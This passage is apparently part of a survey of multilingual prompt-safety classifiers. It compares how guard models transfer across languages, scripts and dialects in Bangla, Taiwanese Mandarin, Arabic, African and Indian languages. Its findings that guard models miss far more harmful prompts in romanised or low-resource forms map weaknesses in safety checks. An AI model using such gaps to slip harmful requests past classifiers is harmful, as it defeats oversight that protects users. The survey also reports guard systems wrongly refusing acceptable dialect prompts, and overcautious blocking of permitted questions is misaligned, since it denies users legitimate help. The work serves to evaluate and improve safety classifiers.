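| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With easy prompts, transfer looks nearly perfect in every language tested. With hard ones, the classifier's performance falls close to chance in Amharic and drops sharply in Telugu and Swahili. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.547 in Amharic.

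The result bears on a dispute about why chat models answer more harmful requests in languages with little text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful prompts remain separable from harmless ones across 23 languages, mostly with an AUC above 0.85. On this view, the models detect the harm but fail to refuse. Balani and Panda report that a new threshold, set with a few examples in the language, recovers much of the lost refusal. They argue that the harmless prompts in that work were too easy to support the conclusion. A classifier can separate easy prompts by style while learning little about harm.

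For a prompt-safety classifier, the answer decides whether a new threshold for each language is enough.

Balani and Panda's hard condition is vulnerable to translation errors because XSTest depends on wordplay that a translator can easily spoil, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. To check, they translated the prompts back into English and measured the overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap (about 68 on a 100-point scale), yet AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though average overlap can miss a single wrong verb, and one verb often decides the label in these prompts.

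### Script and subwords

Bansal and Mishra offer three explanations for why some languages benefit more than others. They suggest that languages in Latin script share subword pieces with the training languages, and that languages with more text in XLM-R's pretraining data have better vectors. They also suggest that Icelandic does worse despite its Latin script because its many word endings cause words to be split into fragments. All three explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test any of them directly.

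CREST's scores do not support the point about script well. CREST-Large averaged 84.9 in the six unseen languages that use Latin script and 84.6 in the five that do not. Marathi, Georgian and Thai all scored above Afrikaans. The evidence on pretraining exposure is three data points, the ranking of Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi as training languages.

Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages, which they chose from clusters, with a different set of 13. A Chinese-trained classifier reached 82.68 on Indic languages, so an arbitrary set of well-resourced languages might have done nearly as well.

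Other studies suggest that the importance of script depends on the kind of model. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) trained classifiers that use only surface features of the text, such as short letter sequences, to sort African news articles by topic and to label sentiment. It measured how much a classifier trained on one language improved on guessing the most common label in another, as a percentage of the improvement from training on all of the target language's own data. Unlike the transferred share, this measure compares the classifier with one trained directly in the target language. The median was 13% for news and 4% for sentiment. For Amharic and Tigrinya, the only pair written in the Ge'ez script, it was 60% to 68% on news.

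Pretrained models can connect words that share no letters, so a shared script matters less for transfer. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) reports more transfer on average between languages that share a script, but script alone cannot predict how well one given language will transfer to another. In the Arabic experiment on general tasks, writing systems similar to Arabic's gave no clear advantage after accounting for starting accuracy.

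Balani and Panda tested the idea about fragments by counting the subword pieces that each translation needed per English word. With Qwen's tokeniser, the count ran from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with more fragments tended to lose more AUC on the hard prompts (the correlation was 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya, and only the second is statistically significant). But Hindi needs slightly more pieces per English word than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), and it lost only 0.069 AUC while Amharic lost 0.416. When the analysis also included translation quality and the amount of text in each language, neither fragmentation nor the amount of text was individually significant. Nine languages are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Balani and Panda suggest training a new tokeniser for Telugu or Amharic and repeating the test, which would be more informative.

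### Related languages

A better test of how relatedness between languages affects transfer comes from hate speech rather than prompts. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained a separate Llama 3 8B classifier on each of 14 languages and tested every classifier on all 14. The texts are untranslated and come mainly from social media. The table compares some of these classifiers with the one trained on the test language. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other posts.

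| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score of the test language's own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| Arabic | Urdu | 70 | 85 |
| Turkish | Arabic | 58 | 91 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

The range is far wider than in CREST. On a balanced test, giving every post the same label scores about 33, so the Chinese classifier was almost useless in Arabic. One reason is that the datasets differ in platform, period and definition of hate as well as in language. CREST translates the same content into each language, which removes these differences and makes transfer look easier than it would be on messages from real users.

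A classifier trained on another language sometimes matched a language's own classifier, and in some of those cases the language's own classifier had little training data. The Persian classifier was trained on 2,060 posts, compared with 9,005 for Indonesian, and the Hindi classifier on 4,171, compared with 9,000 for Urdu. A large training set in a neighbouring language may work as well as a small one in the target language. Bengali doesn't fit this explanation, because it had as many training posts as Urdu.

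Across all 182 pairs of different languages, similarity in grammar and other structural features was the best predictor of transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Overlap in the years when the posts were collected came next, at 0.35, and a difference in dataset size had a weak negative effect. Structural similarity still leaves most of the variation in transfer unexplained. For example, Persian and Indonesian are unrelated but transfer well.

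Bokaei and colleagues also grouped the languages by which pairs transferred well, and trained one classifier on each group. They report an average gain of 5.62 points over single-language training, but the changes in their results table average 2.9 points, and two smaller Gemma models gained 2.4 and 2.1 points. They based the groups on those transfer results, so the gains confirm the pattern in these datasets but don't show that it would hold for a new language.

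Transfer also depended on the kind of hate. Classifiers could detect explicit slurs and death wishes even in languages distant from the one they were trained on. A classifier trained on Spanish caught crude insults in Chinese but missed a remark that used an eighth-century emperor to disparage women. One trained on Korean caught more of this kind of indirect remark.

### Making the vectors match

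If transfer depends on how well a model's vectors match across languages, a developer can look for the layer where they match best. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMNIGUARD* with Llama 3.3 70B, which produces a vector for each message at each layer. They scored each layer by taking the average similarity between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, then subtracting the average similarity between the vectors of sentences that are not translations of each other. Layer 57 scored highest.

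They then trained a small classifier on the vectors from that layer, using 2,800 English examples from Aegis translated into 52 other languages and 20 artificial codes such as base64. They used half of the resulting 73 versions for training. The classifier averaged 86.2% accuracy over the natural languages and 73.1% over the codes, whose vectors matched English far less well. This is some evidence that matching vectors help, although the model may also be worse at reading codes. On unseen languages, the classifier beat versions of PolyGuard and DuoGuard fine-tuned on the same languages. Several of the test sets, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is again recall.

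A developer can also bring the vectors for different languages closer together during training. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for jailbreak prompts in 11 languages. Besides using the usual loss, they penalised the model when the vectors of jailbreaks in different languages were far apart, or when a jailbreak's vector was close to a harmless prompt's. The detector's F1 was 98.5, and 97.1 on languages absent from training. The data has only 3,471 prompts, translated from a smaller English set, so the 97.1 is convincing only if the test prompts are not translations of training prompts.

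Calculating how much of the gain transfers requires scores before and after fine-tuning on one underrepresented language, both in that language and in its neighbours. No published test of either method provides these. The closest is the test of IndicGuard, the guard model with the doubtful false-alarm rate. Bramhecha and colleagues trained it on several Indian languages at once and report that it transferred successfully to six others, including Assamese and Nepali, with weaker results on prompts tied to a particular culture.

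## Do the gains survive a change of script, dialect or culture?

A classifier can perform much worse when people write the same language in a different script. One Bangla classifier, fine-tuned only on prompts in Bangla script, had an F1 of 87.2 on that script and 39.4 on the same prompts in Latin letters. Fine-tuning on both scripts closed most of the gap. The evidence on dialects is mixed. The most detailed study of local culture is about chatbots' refusals, so it provides only indirect evidence about classifiers.

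### Bangla in three written forms

Roughly 250 million people speak Bangla, also called Bengali. Online, they write it in Bangla script, in Latin letters (romanised Bangla), or mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) puts every prompt into all three forms, so any difference in a classifier's score comes from how the prompt is written, not what it asks for.

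The 10,245 prompts come from five safety datasets and a collection of negative product reviews, which were turned into harmless customer-support requests with templates. Fixed rules map each source's labels to four levels: safe, offensive (insulting, but not a request for harmful help), harmful and severe.

A translation model rewrote each prompt in Latin letters. To make the code-mixed version, software translated the prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, matched the words, and replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with their translations. All versions of a prompt stayed in the same split.

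The classifier, also called BanglaShield, is a 237-million-parameter encoder fine-tuned from MuRIL, a model for Indian languages whose pretraining included transliterated text. Kabir and colleagues trained it on 7,172 prompts in all three forms, and trained three more versions on one form each. The table gives the average F1 over the four levels.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
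|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script carries over fairly well to code-mixed prompts, probably because most of their words are still in Bangla script. It carries over badly to romanised prompts, where the classifier scores 39.4. That is better than the 13 it would get by calling everything safe, but its accuracy is only 43%. The classifier needed labelled romanised prompts to do well on them, even though MuRIL's pretraining included transliterated text.

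Training on all three forms beat training on the matching form alone by 0.6 points on Bangla script, 2.4 on code-mixed prompts and 4.2 on romanised ones. The extra forms did not reduce performance on Bangla script, so one classifier could serve all three.

Existing guard models have the same weakness. Here "harmful" covers the offensive, harmful and severe levels together.

| Classifier | Harmful missed, Bangla script | Harmful missed, code-mixed | Harmful missed, romanised | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, romanised |
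|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many harmful prompts in romanised Bangla as in Bangla script. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe prompts, up from 1% in Bangla script. Six general models, given only the names of the four levels, called 47.0% of the harmful prompts safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanised Bangla. Gemma 4 31B's rate hardly changed, while Command A+ called 87.8% of the romanised harmful prompts safe.

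BanglaShield's own miss rate of 1% or less is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are product complaints built from templates, and no harmful prompt comes from that source. A classifier can therefore separate most safe prompts from harmful ones by recognising a complaint about a purchase. The test doesn't show how the classifier would treat a harmless question about drugs or suicide.

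A similar problem affects the result on culture-specific harm. One of the six sources contains prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. BanglaShield put 84.3% of these at the right level, while the general models averaged 9.0%. But 88 of the 108 test prompts from this source are labelled severe, so a classifier that labelled them all severe would score 81.5%.

None of this undermines the comparison between written forms, because each form has the same requests and labels. The main doubt about that comparison is whether the automatically produced versions resemble what people type, since nobody checked them by hand. Kabir and colleagues also report only one training run.

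### Spelling errors and regional Bangla

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, cover more kinds of variation with much less data. They used rules to make romanised, misspelled, code-mixed and "Banglish" (romanised Bangla with English nouns) versions of 482 standard Bangla prompts. The dialect prompts come from a separate collection of regional hate speech. The full set has 2,366 prompts, each labelled unsafe, safe or "safe-sensitive", meaning a delicate question that a chatbot should still answer.

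Their classifier is far simpler than an encoder. It weighs words and short letter sequences in the original message and in copies with common misspellings corrected and Bangla hints added for common romanised words. It blocks a prompt when the estimated probability of "unsafe" is at least 43%. It also holds back a prompt when no label has a probability above 55%, because the prediction is considered too uncertain.

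On the test set, the classifier caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts and flagged 20.0% of the others. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 55.2% and flagged 13.3%. Hassan and Hossain state that the test has 354 prompts, but these percentages fit only a set of 96 unsafe prompts and 90 others, or 186 in total.

They report what happened when the classifier screened messages for several chatbots, but not its recall for each written form. The table gives the results for TigerLLM-1B, a small Bangla model and the only one whose figures are consistent with the full set of 354 prompts. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

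| Written form | Unsafe prompts not refused | Other prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bangla | 3 of 41 | 10 of 30 |
| Romanised | 3 of 41 | 8 of 30 |
| Banglish | 2 of 16 | 5 of 15 |
| Code-mixed | 3 of 23 | 6 of 17 |
| Misspelled | 4 of 41 | 13 of 30 |
| Dialect | 3 of 42 | 17 of 28 |

Few unsafe prompts got through in any form. The system mostly erred by refusing acceptable prompts, especially in dialect, where it refused 17 of 28. Almost all of these refusals came from the classifier, since TigerLLM refused only about 2% of acceptable prompts without it. The uncertainty rule probably explains much of the pattern, because a classifier that relies on familiar words will be unsure about a message full of unfamiliar ones.

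The dialect prompts also differ from the rest in content, so dialect may not be the whole cause. Hassan and Hossain did not train a version on standard Bangla alone, so their results can't show how much training on the other forms helped.

The two Bangla datasets also differ on what counts as harmful. Both draw on XSafety, a multilingual set of safety prompts. Kabir and colleagues label every XSafety prompt on mental health as harmful and every one on ethics as offensive. Hassan and Hossain's examples of acceptable prompts include a question about how to talk calmly with a friend who is always negative, and another about balancing privacy and the public interest. If BanglaShield's test contains prompts like these, some of the guard models' "misses" were correct.

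### Mandarin as people use it in Taiwan

A language can also differ between places that share a written standard. In Taiwan, *xífù* usually means a daughter-in-law, but in other Mandarin-speaking regions it often means a wife. Norms differ too, so a prompt about same-sex marriage might get one label in Taiwan and another in Singapore. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned a guard model for Taiwan because existing guard models that handle Mandarin can miss such differences.

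Their data comes from two public collections: conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and posts from PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Two automatic moderation services picked out suspicious prompts, which at least two people then labelled. This produced 669 unsafe prompts, but only 48 came from the chatbot. To get more unsafe requests, the team had an uncensored language model turn safe chatbot prompts into harmful ones, and annotators approved 633 of the results. With safe prompts added, the dataset has 18,134 prompts, 7.2% of them unsafe.

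The team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA on 16,267 of these prompts, making about one pass through them on a single GPU. The test set has 665 other prompts from the same data, 133 of them unsafe.

| Measure | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| Safe prompts flagged | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 67.6 | 96.5 |
| AUPRC | 65.4 | 97.0 |

TWGuard also had a higher F1 than ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard, NVIDIA's guard model and Qwen3Guard. The last two had trained on far more Mandarin, about 37,000 and 107,000 examples respectively. AUPRC rose, so fine-tuning improved the ranking of prompts as well as the cut-off.

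The errors of the older models support the idea that local usage matters. About 69% of the 58 unsafe prompts that Llama Guard missed used a style of rhetorical question common on Taiwanese forums, in which an insult or slur is phrased as idle curiosity. It also missed a vulgar term from Taiwanese Hokkien, another language spoken in Taiwan, that people write with Chinese characters chosen for their sound.

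Qwen3Guard in strict mode made the opposite error, flagging 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The topic is ordinary in Taiwan but sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

Some of the gain must come from something other than Taiwanese usage. The training and test prompts share two source collections, an annotation policy and a method for generating unsafe requests, and only TWGuard had a chance to learn these. The team also drew safe prompts from text that the automatic services had scored as low in toxicity, which helps keep the false-alarm rate low.

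The only test on text from outside Taiwan is ToxicChat, which is in English. TWGuard scored an F1 of 64.5 on it, against 53.8 for Llama Guard, so training on Taiwanese text does not seem to have harmed performance in English. Chu and colleagues took the Llama Guard figure from the Qwen3Guard report instead of measuring it themselves. They did not test Mandarin from mainland China, Singapore or Malaysia, where a classifier tuned to Taiwanese norms might do better or worse than the original.

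### Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers usually chat in a regional dialect instead of Modern Standard Arabic. *ArabicDialectSafety*, by Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of how well a prompt classifier handles these dialects. Native speakers wrote 24,051 prompts in the standard language and five dialects. The researchers fine-tuned MARBERTv2, an encoder pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, on prompts from all six varieties.

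The table shows F1 scores for separating safe from unsafe prompts and for identifying the type of harm. It also shows which topics the safe prompts cover, according to the dataset's published counts.

| Variety | Prompts in the dataset | Topics of the safe prompts | F1, safe or unsafe | F1, kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 11,619 | Self-harm, harming others, harassment | 96 | 91 |
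| Syrian | 5,190 | The same three and adult content | 96 | 91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | Self-harm, harming others, harassment | 85 | 69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | Adult content only | 96 | 92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | Adult content only | 97 | 84 |
| Algerian | 984 | Adult content only | 95 | 80 |

Moroccan Arabic stands out for its low score, ten points below Algerian. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary is more distant and that the training data contains less Moroccan Arabic. The amount of data is unlikely to be the reason, since Algerian has less than half as many prompts.

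The choice of safe prompts better explains the high Algerian and Palestinian scores. In those two dialects, every safe prompt falls under adult content and no unsafe prompt does. A classifier could get everything right by recognising the topic, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it handles either dialect. In Moroccan, the safe prompts share their topics with unsafe ones, so the classifier has to judge what the user wants. The same is true of Syrian and standard Arabic, where it still scored 96, so Moroccan does seem harder.

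On this dataset, a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences reached an overall F1 of 93, close to MARBERTv2's 95. Adding a tag that names the dialect did not change MARBERTv2's overall F1 on the safe-or-unsafe task.

Zaghouani and colleagues trained their classifier on all six varieties, so its scores don't measure transfer from one to another. They cite earlier work in which filters trained on standard Arabic failed on dialects, but they did not train a classifier on standard Arabic alone to measure the loss.

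Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) compare dialects more strictly in *SalamahBench*, but they test guard models on chatbots' answers rather than on prompts. They collected 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and had Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Arabic chatbots answered the prompts, and three guard models judged the answers.

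The effect of Arabic dialect on the share of unsafe answers depended on the chatbot. Averaged over eleven kinds of harm, the share rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 25.4% in the dialects for Karnak, and from 11.4% to 12.9% for Fanar. For ALLaM it fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, but that difference could be due to chance.

These changes reflect how the chatbots behave far more than how well the guard models handle dialect. Of 1,440 sampled answers that people labelled, 98.5% were in standard Arabic, whatever the dialect of the prompt. Abdelnasser and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how well guard models handle answers written in dialect.

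Judged against the human labels, results varied widely between guard models. Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 89.0% of the unsafe answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% and PolyGuard 6.7%. The sample somewhat favours Qwen3Guard because it contains too few of the unsafe answers that all three models missed. Answers that no guard model had flagged made up only about half of the sample, but they are the great majority of all answers.

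The ranking of dialects also depends on the guard model. When the multilingual model Qwen 3.8 27B answered the prompts in Moroccan instead of standard Arabic, the share of answers judged unsafe rose from 0.3% to 3.0% according to Llama Guard 4 and from 1.4% to 3.6% according to Qwen3Guard, but fell from 1.0% to 0.5% according to PolyGuard.

### Literal and localised versions of a request

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built the LoDNA dataset to test changes in a prompt's local setting, rather than its dialect or script, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful English questions with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the translations to make a literal version. Native speakers then rewrote each question to fit local customs and phrasing, keeping the harmful intent.

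The study measures how language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent these prompts internally. At each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, *r*(English), is the direction in which harm moves the vector. Earlier research linked this direction to whether a model refuses. They calculated *r*(target) in the same way for each African language, then measured

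retained share = 100 × [*r*(target) · *r*(English)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)].

In an invented example with two-number vectors, *r*(English) is (4, 0) and *r*(target) is (0.4, 3), so the retained share is 100 × 1.6 / 16 = 10%. Harm moves the vector substantially in the target language, but mostly at right angles to the English direction. A negative share means that harm moves the vector against the English direction.

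The table gives the retained share at layer 16, with the literal version before the slash and the localised version after it.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

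Every share is below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. Localising the prompts lowered the share in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three percentage points. The literal and localised directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical. So whatever separates the African-language prompts from English affects plain translations almost as much as localised ones.

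Part of that similarity comes from the method, which computes both directions by subtracting the same average of safe prompts. Anything that sets those safe prompts apart, such as topic or length, therefore shifts both directions the same way.

Oppong and colleagues claim only a correlation, as they did not alter the vectors to see whether refusals changed. They add that tokenisers break Amharic into many fragments, which may distort the vectors before any safety-related processing, and that larger models may behave differently.

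The study concerns refusals, so its link to classifiers is indirect. If the pattern holds for the vectors a classifier uses, a boundary learned only from English would do badly in these languages, but one learned from labels in Hausa could still work well, since harm does move the vectors there. A classifier trained on literal translations might then also handle localised prompts. That would fit CultureGuard's gain of only about one point from cultural adaptation, but nobody has tested it on LoDNA. CREST caught only about half of the harmful questions in a cultural test, which is a reason for caution.

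### Choosing the training data

The Bangla results strongly support training on every script that users write in. This takes little work, because prompts keep their labels when software converts them to another script. But a program spells romanised Bangla consistently, while real users' spelling varies because there is no standard. Kabir and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the output of the same program, so its score of 84.4 on romanised prompts is probably higher than it would get on real messages. They also cite earlier research in which artificial code-mixed text improved models less than real code-mixed text did. A few hundred real romanised messages would make a better test set than thousands of converted ones.

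Each script and dialect, like each language, needs safe prompts on the same topics as its harmful ones. This matters most for dialects, where safe prompts are often the hardest to find and where BanglaVeilGuard wrongly refused the most questions.

For a regional variety of a well-resourced language, a small amount of local data may be enough. Chu and colleagues retrained TWGuard on 1,078 prompts, half of them unsafe and none synthetic. Its F1 was 95.6, less than a point below the full version's, and its recall was higher, at 97.7%. But false alarms rose from 1 to 9 of the 532 safe test prompts. Adding the synthetic unsafe prompts, and more safe ones to keep the balance, reduced false alarms to 5. These counts are small, but they suggest first collecting about a thousand labelled local prompts, then reducing false alarms by adding ordinary safe messages, which are much easier to find.

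## Is a separate classifier for each language worth building?

A separate classifier for each language is usually not worth building as a first step. In the most direct comparison, on ten Indian languages and English, one joint classifier did as well as eleven separate ones. A separate classifier makes most sense for an operator that serves one community whose slang, spelling or rules a broader classifier gets wrong. Translating messages into English first suits languages with almost no text, but only where a good translator exists.

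### Two opposite proposals

Zamir and colleagues, who adapted chat models to Chichewa and Māori, suggest building guard models for single low-resource languages or small language families. They expect such guards to give developers more control than safety training of the chat model alone. They leave this to future work and did not build or test a guard model.

Bansal and Mishra argue for universal classifiers. They write that training repeatedly on languages with similar structure is redundant, and that a classifier that covers 100 languages after training on 13 costs less to build and maintain. Their classifier is also small enough to run on a phone. But they compared it only with multilingual and English classifiers, not with a set of single-language ones. In their closest experiment to that comparison, training on Hindi matched direct training on Sindhi and Assamese to within a point.

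The disagreement turns on how much a language's own training data adds to what a model can learn from other languages.

### The case for one language, or one place

The best argument for a narrow classifier is that broad ones miss local usage. Hassan and Hossain point out that PolyGuard and CultureGuard both widened coverage, but neither project was designed around Bangla or studied its romanised, English-mixed or regional forms. The Bangla results described earlier support this argument, since PolyGuard missed 60% of harmful prompts in romanised Bangla.

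Even a single language is sometimes too broad for one classifier. Chu and colleagues note that in Mandarin, Spanish, German and Hindustani, the same word can mean different things in different places. So a Spanish classifier might need one version for Mexico and another for Spain.

A single-language classifier is also easier to change. Retraining a joint classifier to fix a problem in Tamil may change its scores in every other language, so the operator has to retest all of those languages.

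However, the gains from local tuning in Singapore, Taiwan and Bangladesh are mainly evidence that local data helps, and a joint classifier could train on the same data. To find out whether separate classifiers work better, researchers have to train both kinds on the same examples.

### IndicGuard: one joint model against eleven separate ones

Bramhecha and colleagues did this for Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Urdu and English. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 using LoRA at rank 16, in one pass through the data. They stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits so that training would fit on two older GPUs with 14.5 gigabytes of memory each. IndicGuard reads a prompt, with or without a chatbot's reply, and writes a short verdict on each, plus the categories of harm.

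Each language has 25,007 training examples and 1,964 test examples, all derived from the CultureGuard dataset. They cover generic harms, jailbreaks and culture-specific harms. Google Translate produced the generic and jailbreak examples from English and the culture-specific ones from Hindi. The Hindi examples were translations of English prompts that a model had rewritten for India. A culture-specific example in Tamil was therefore translated from English to Hindi and then to Tamil, rather than written by a Tamil speaker.

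One published example is a request in Marathi for help with an essay supporting the British Raj. The dataset labels it unsafe, as identity hate, though a history teacher might disagree with that label.

Bramhecha and colleagues trained one model on all eleven languages and a separate model for each. The table shows F1 on prompts for models trained on all three kinds of data.

| Language | Separate models | Joint model, appendix | Joint model, main results |
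|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.4 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Bengali | 84.5 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Gujarati | 84.5 | 84.2 | 88.6 |
| Hindi | 84.2 | 84.2 | 88.7 |
| Kannada | 84.1 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| Malayalam | 84.2 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Marathi | 85.1 | 84.9 | 88.6 |
| Punjabi | 84.2 | 84.2 | 88.0 |
| Tamil | 83.6 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Telugu | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Urdu | 83.6 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| **Mean** | 84.4 | 84.6 | 88.0 |

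The separate models score 3.3 points below the main results in Bengali and 4.5 points below in Hindi, but Bramhecha and colleagues do not state that the two sets of figures come from the same test prompts. They also do not explain why a joint model in their appendix, trained on the same three kinds of data, scores 3.4 points lower on average than the joint model in the main results.

The two appendix columns give the fairer comparison, and their scores are almost equal. The joint model scores higher in six languages and the separate models in five. With 1,964 test prompts per language, each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than any gap between the two columns. The joint model also scored slightly higher when both kinds of model were trained on less varied data, by 0.9 points with only generic examples and by 1.1 points with generic and culture-specific ones.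 On chatbots' replies, it scored 0.5 points higher.

Even this pair needs some caution, because the appendix table for the joint model trained on generic data must draw on more than one test set. It lists accuracy on prompts as 81.9% for all languages combined but at least 84.4% in each language, and a combined accuracy cannot be lower than the accuracy of every part.

The tie may also depend on the data, which contains versions of the same prompts in all eleven languages. The joint model therefore saw eleven wordings of each request but no request that the separate models lacked. Normally, a small language would have a few hundred prompts while its larger neighbours had many thousands. Joint training should help more in that case, but IndicGuard does not test it because every language has the same amount of data.

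Joint training did not save any computing here, since one pass through 275,000 examples takes about the same amount whether one model trains on all of them or eleven models split them. The savings come later, when the operator has one model to store, update and run instead of eleven.

### IndicGuard on languages it never saw

Bramhecha and colleagues also tested the joint model on six Indian languages that were absent from its training. The table gives F1 on prompts.

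| Language | Generic | Culture-specific | Jailbreak | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 11 trained languages | 86.7 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 88.0 |
| Nepali | 81.5 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| Assamese | 81.1 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Maithili | 77.6 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| Sanskrit | 77.9 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 79.1 |
| Dogri | 75.5 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| Konkani | 73.0 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 75.3 |

They describe the loss as marginal, about 4% to 8%, but across all prompts it ranges from 4 points in Nepali to 13 in Konkani and averages 8. Even with that loss, the classifier is useful for a language with no safety data. These are favourable cases, though, because all six languages are related to Hindi and all but Assamese normally use its script. There is also no score for Gemma before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the performance came from the training.

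In the trained languages, culture-specific prompts were the hardest of the three kinds to classify, scoring 1.6 points below generic ones. Bramhecha and colleagues expected culture-specific examples to transfer worst to new languages. This was true for chatbots' replies, but for prompts, the average score in the unseen languages was 77.8 for both culture-specific and generic examples. The culture-specific examples describe India in general rather than, say, Konkani speakers in Goa, so this test could easily miss the harms that matter most in one community.

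### A regional classifier against a broad one

IndicGuard also offers some evidence on whether a regional classifier beats one built for many languages. It outscored CultureGuard on prompts by an average of 6.2 points across the eleven languages. Bramhecha and colleagues favour its deeper coverage of Indian languages as the explanation.

Language coverage seems to explain little of IndicGuard's lead over CultureGuard. CultureGuard was trained on English and Hindi but none of the other nine languages. IndicGuard led by 3.1 points in English, 5.6 in Hindi and an average of 6.6 in the other nine. If coverage were the main cause, the lead in Hindi should have been much smaller than in those nine. More likely, IndicGuard benefited in every language from training on data made the same way as the test data.

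CultureGuard's own scores are consistent with this. The broad classifier averaged 81.3 in the nine Indian languages it had never trained on, including Punjabi and Kannada. That is less than two points below its score of 83.1 in Hindi, the only Indian language it had trained on.

The ten Indian languages in this comparison are also only loosely a "family", since Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are unrelated to Hindi and the others. Their main link is that they are spoken in the same country, with its politics and its religious and caste tensions, and a regional classifier can reasonably be organised around shared harms instead of shared grammar.

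AfriGuard has the same design. Azime and colleagues trained one encoder with 270 million parameters on English and ten languages from West, East and Southern Africa, several of them unrelated. They compare it with a much larger guard model, ShieldGemma 9B, but that model did little better than chance in African languages, so matching it is a weak test.

Better evidence comes from Azime and colleagues' experiment with Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual chat model from Cohere. They fine-tuned it on prompts paired with suitable replies, then asked it to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Its average F1 in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8, a like-for-like gain from one model trained on a whole region. However, they did not train a separate model for each language for comparison.

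### How many languages a broad classifier needs

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how the number of training languages affects the performance of CultureGuard, a multilingual classifier. They trained versions on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and measured average F1 on two prompt tests, which cover 17 languages each and 20 in total.

| Training languages | Languages added at this step | CultureGuard test | PolyGuardPrompts |
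|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.3 | 79.0 |

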